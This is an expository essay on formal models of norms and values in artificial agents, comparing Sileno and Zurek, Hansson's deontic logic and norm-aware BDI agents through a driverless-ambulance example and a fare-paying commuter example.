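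The idea of minimum levels fits speed limits better than the rule about keeping left. Before there is any rule or custom, neither side of the road is safer, so requiring a minimum level of safety gives no reason to choose the left. Driving on the right becomes dangerous only once other people keep left. A legislator can still appeal to safety to justify having some rule about which side to drive on, but cannot derive the keep-left rule from it.

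### Resolving conflicts and judging norms

An agent may be subject to norms from several sources, each with its own acceptable region. If these regions have no action in common in some state, the agent cannot comply with all the norms. For such cases, Sileno and Zurek use a function θ that takes the sources, the values and the state, and returns rules about which norms to override. They don't specify how θ works. It might use a ranking of values, or override a norm only when this would produce a large enough benefit or prevent a value from falling below a minimum level.

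Values also serve to judge a norm. Suppose an agent has a minimum level for each value. An obligation to perform an action in some state is then:

- strongly acceptable to the agent if the action reaches the minimum for every value
- strongly unacceptable if it reaches the minimum for none
- weakly acceptable otherwise

Sileno and Zurek call this endorsement and distinguish it from following a norm, which depends on how the agent's own norms fit the group's. The fit is worst when the group forbids something the agent's own norms require. A person may therefore follow a norm without endorsing it, such as a commuter who always pays a toll but thinks it serves no purpose.

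The test of endorsement is rather coarse. An obligation that reaches nine of ten minimums and one that reaches a single minimum are both weakly acceptable. The test also ignores the alternatives, so an obligation can be strongly acceptable even if another action would be much better for every value. (The norm promotion function of Serramia and colleagues at least considers how bad it is to skip the action.)

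Sileno and Zurek call their formalisation a sketch, not a fully fledged model. They leave out the details of particular theories of norms and values to keep it flexible. This is reasonable for a general architecture, but it omits the hardest part, which is deciding when values should override a norm.

### From "better" to "ought"

Hansson (2001), in *The Structure of Values and Norms*, uses logic to examine whether normative concepts such as "ought" can be defined in terms of evaluative ones such as "good" and "better". In *Norms and Values* (1991), he had already examined the most obvious definitions. Many utilitarians hold that we ought to do whatever is best, and other philosophers have equated what we ought to do with what is good. If either were right, "ought" would have a property Hansson calls positivity: if you ought to do A, and B is at least as good as A, then you ought to do B.

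Two of his examples show that it doesn't. In the first, I owe Adam money. I can ask John to deliver it or pay in some other way, and the difference has no moral importance. I ought to do one or the other, but I have no duty to choose either one in particular. Yet at least one of these options must be as good as "one or the other", so positivity would make that option a duty.

In the second, somebody is in danger at sea. I ought to try to save them, either by risking my own life or by doing everything I safely can. Risking my life is better, but it is not a duty.

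Wrongness is more closely tied to value than duty is. Hansson proposes that if an action is wrong, any action that is at least as bad is also wrong, a property he calls negativity. The same doesn't hold for duty, because an action can be so good that it goes beyond what duty requires. Hansson says negativity can't be proved, only supported by examples and the lack of counterexamples.

Hansson concludes that in an idealised language with enough words for degrees of badness, one of them would apply to exactly the actions that are wrong. We could then say that an action is obligatory if failing to do it is bad to at least that degree. The word "bad" only approximates this, since it is bad to linger at a restaurant table while others are waiting, but most people wouldn't call it wrong.

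This doesn't reduce norms to values. Even if "wrong" and some word for badness applied to the same actions, the two words would differ in meaning, because norms guide action in a way that evaluations do not. A ranking from better to worse also doesn't show where wrongness begins, so someone has to set that point separately, as with Sileno and Zurek's minimum levels.

Hansson's book bases a deontic logic on a similar principle: if p is obligatory, and not-q is at least as bad as not-p, then q is obligatory. This avoids a well-known problem in standard deontic logic, where a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Under Hansson's principle, the second duty would follow only if leaving the letter unposted and unburned were at least as bad as failing to post it. It presumably isn't, because failing to post it includes burning it.

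However, the logic also blocks some reasonable inferences. If you ought to spend the day with a grieving friend and can't do so without postponing a holiday, it seems that you ought to postpone the holiday. This conclusion doesn't follow in the logic. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Hansson acknowledges that nobody has yet found a plausible semantics that is as simple as that of standard deontic logic but avoids its implausible consequences.

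### An ambulance at the park gate

The three positions lead to different results when the best action lies outside the acceptable region. Suppose the park has a sign forbidding vehicles instead of bollards, and a driverless ambulance with a medical crew arrives to help the person with the heart attack. The following scores, from 0 to 10, are only illustrative:

| Option | Patient's life | Other visitors' safety | Total | Complies? |
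|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive into the park | 9 | 6 | 15 | no |
| stop at the gate and send the crew on foot | 3 | 10 | 13 | yes |
| drive past | 0 | 10 | 10 | yes |

Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ambulance should drive into the park, but their formal method reaches this conclusion only with a suitable list of values. They say that the ban serves the safety of park users, and the patient is a park user too. If safety is the only value in the model, the argument for saving the patient and the argument for protecting the other visitors rest on the same value. The two arguments then defeat each other, and no ranking of values can resolve the conflict. A designer could solve this by treating the patient's life and the other visitors' safety as separate values and ranking the patient's life higher.

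In Sileno and Zurek's model, the ambulance stops at the gate because that option has the highest total value, 13, within the acceptable region. The function θ makes no difference, because there is only one norm and it leaves two acceptable options. If a hospital rule also required the ambulance to take the fastest route to the patient, the two norms would conflict. A version of θ with a minimum of 5 for the patient's life would then override the ban, since stopping at the gate scores only 3 on that value. The result therefore depends on whether someone has expressed the reason for driving in as a norm.

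If both values have a minimum of 5, an obligation to stop at the gate would be only weakly acceptable, while an obligation to drive in would be strongly acceptable. This gives the city a reason to revise the ban, but revising it would not help this patient in time.

Hansson's principle of negativity also implies that a moral code cannot forbid the best option and permit worse ones. Suppose that the total measures how good each option is overall, and that driving in is wrong. Stopping at the gate and driving past are both worse, so they must be wrong too. Either driving in is not wrong in this case, or the ambulance faces a dilemma in which every option is wrong. In dilemmas, Hansson keeps the conflicting moral requirements but adds a separate prescription to guide action, so an agent that cannot avoid doing wrong is still not free to do whatever it likes.

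Because the acceptable region in Sileno and Zurek's model doesn't depend on the value function, the model can forbid an action while permitting a worse one, which negativity rules out. This isn't a contradiction if the region represents the law, since laws can do the same, but it is a problem if the region is supposed to represent what is morally right. For a machine whose judgement nobody has tested, there is a good case for keeping the legal limit and adding an exception for emergencies. The exception would help this patient, but not in situations that nobody anticipated.

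### Software agents that can choose to violate norms

Many programmers build agents on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. It commits to a plan that suits its beliefs and the goal it is pursuing.

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, compares earlier systems. One handles prohibitions by suppressing plans, so an ambulance using it could not decide to break a ban on driving into the park. Another, N-2APL, gives priorities to goals and sanctions, so the ambulance could drive in if reaching the patient had a higher priority than avoiding the penalty. A third, ν-BDI, decides which norms to violate by comparing utilities, which someone has to supply.

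Winikoff and colleagues turn each norm into a goal with three plans: one for violating it, one for complying with it and one for when it doesn't apply. They label the plans with "valuings", which are concrete properties such as speed, cost or loss of reputation. The agent's preferences over these valuings can depend on its values, and it chooses a plan only if it prefers no other available plan. The preferences must not be circular, but they can leave some options unranked.

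In their example, a commuter can walk, drive, share a ride or take a train, and train passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The ticket has a cost of 1 and the fine a cost of 1.5, which takes into account the chance of getting caught. The agent multiplies the cost of the ticket by a factor that is low if it values spending on the public good. The results include:

| Values sustainability? | Factor for the ticket | Car available? | Choice |
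|---|---|---|---|
| no | irrelevant | yes | drive |
| yes | 0.5 | no | take the train with a ticket |
| yes | 2 | no | take the train without a ticket |
| yes | 1 | yes, and cheaper than the ticket or fine | drive |

In the second row, the ticket counts as 0.5, less than the fine, so the agent adds buying a ticket to its plan. In the third, the ticket counts as 2, and the agent knowingly breaks the rule. In the last, the norm makes the agent change its plan altogether, because an agent unaware of the norm would have treated the train as free.

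Under this method, the ambulance could plan either to enter the park, with the valuings "fast" and "fine", or to stay out. It would enter if it preferred reaching the patient quickly to avoiding a fine, but so would a delivery van that wanted a short cut and could easily afford the fine. The method represents the ban mainly by its penalty, and visitors' safety affects the decision only if the designer adds it as another valuing. An agent could then treat the two vehicles differently for the reason Bench-Capon and Modgil would give, that a small risk to visitors is worth taking to save a patient but not to save a few minutes on a delivery.
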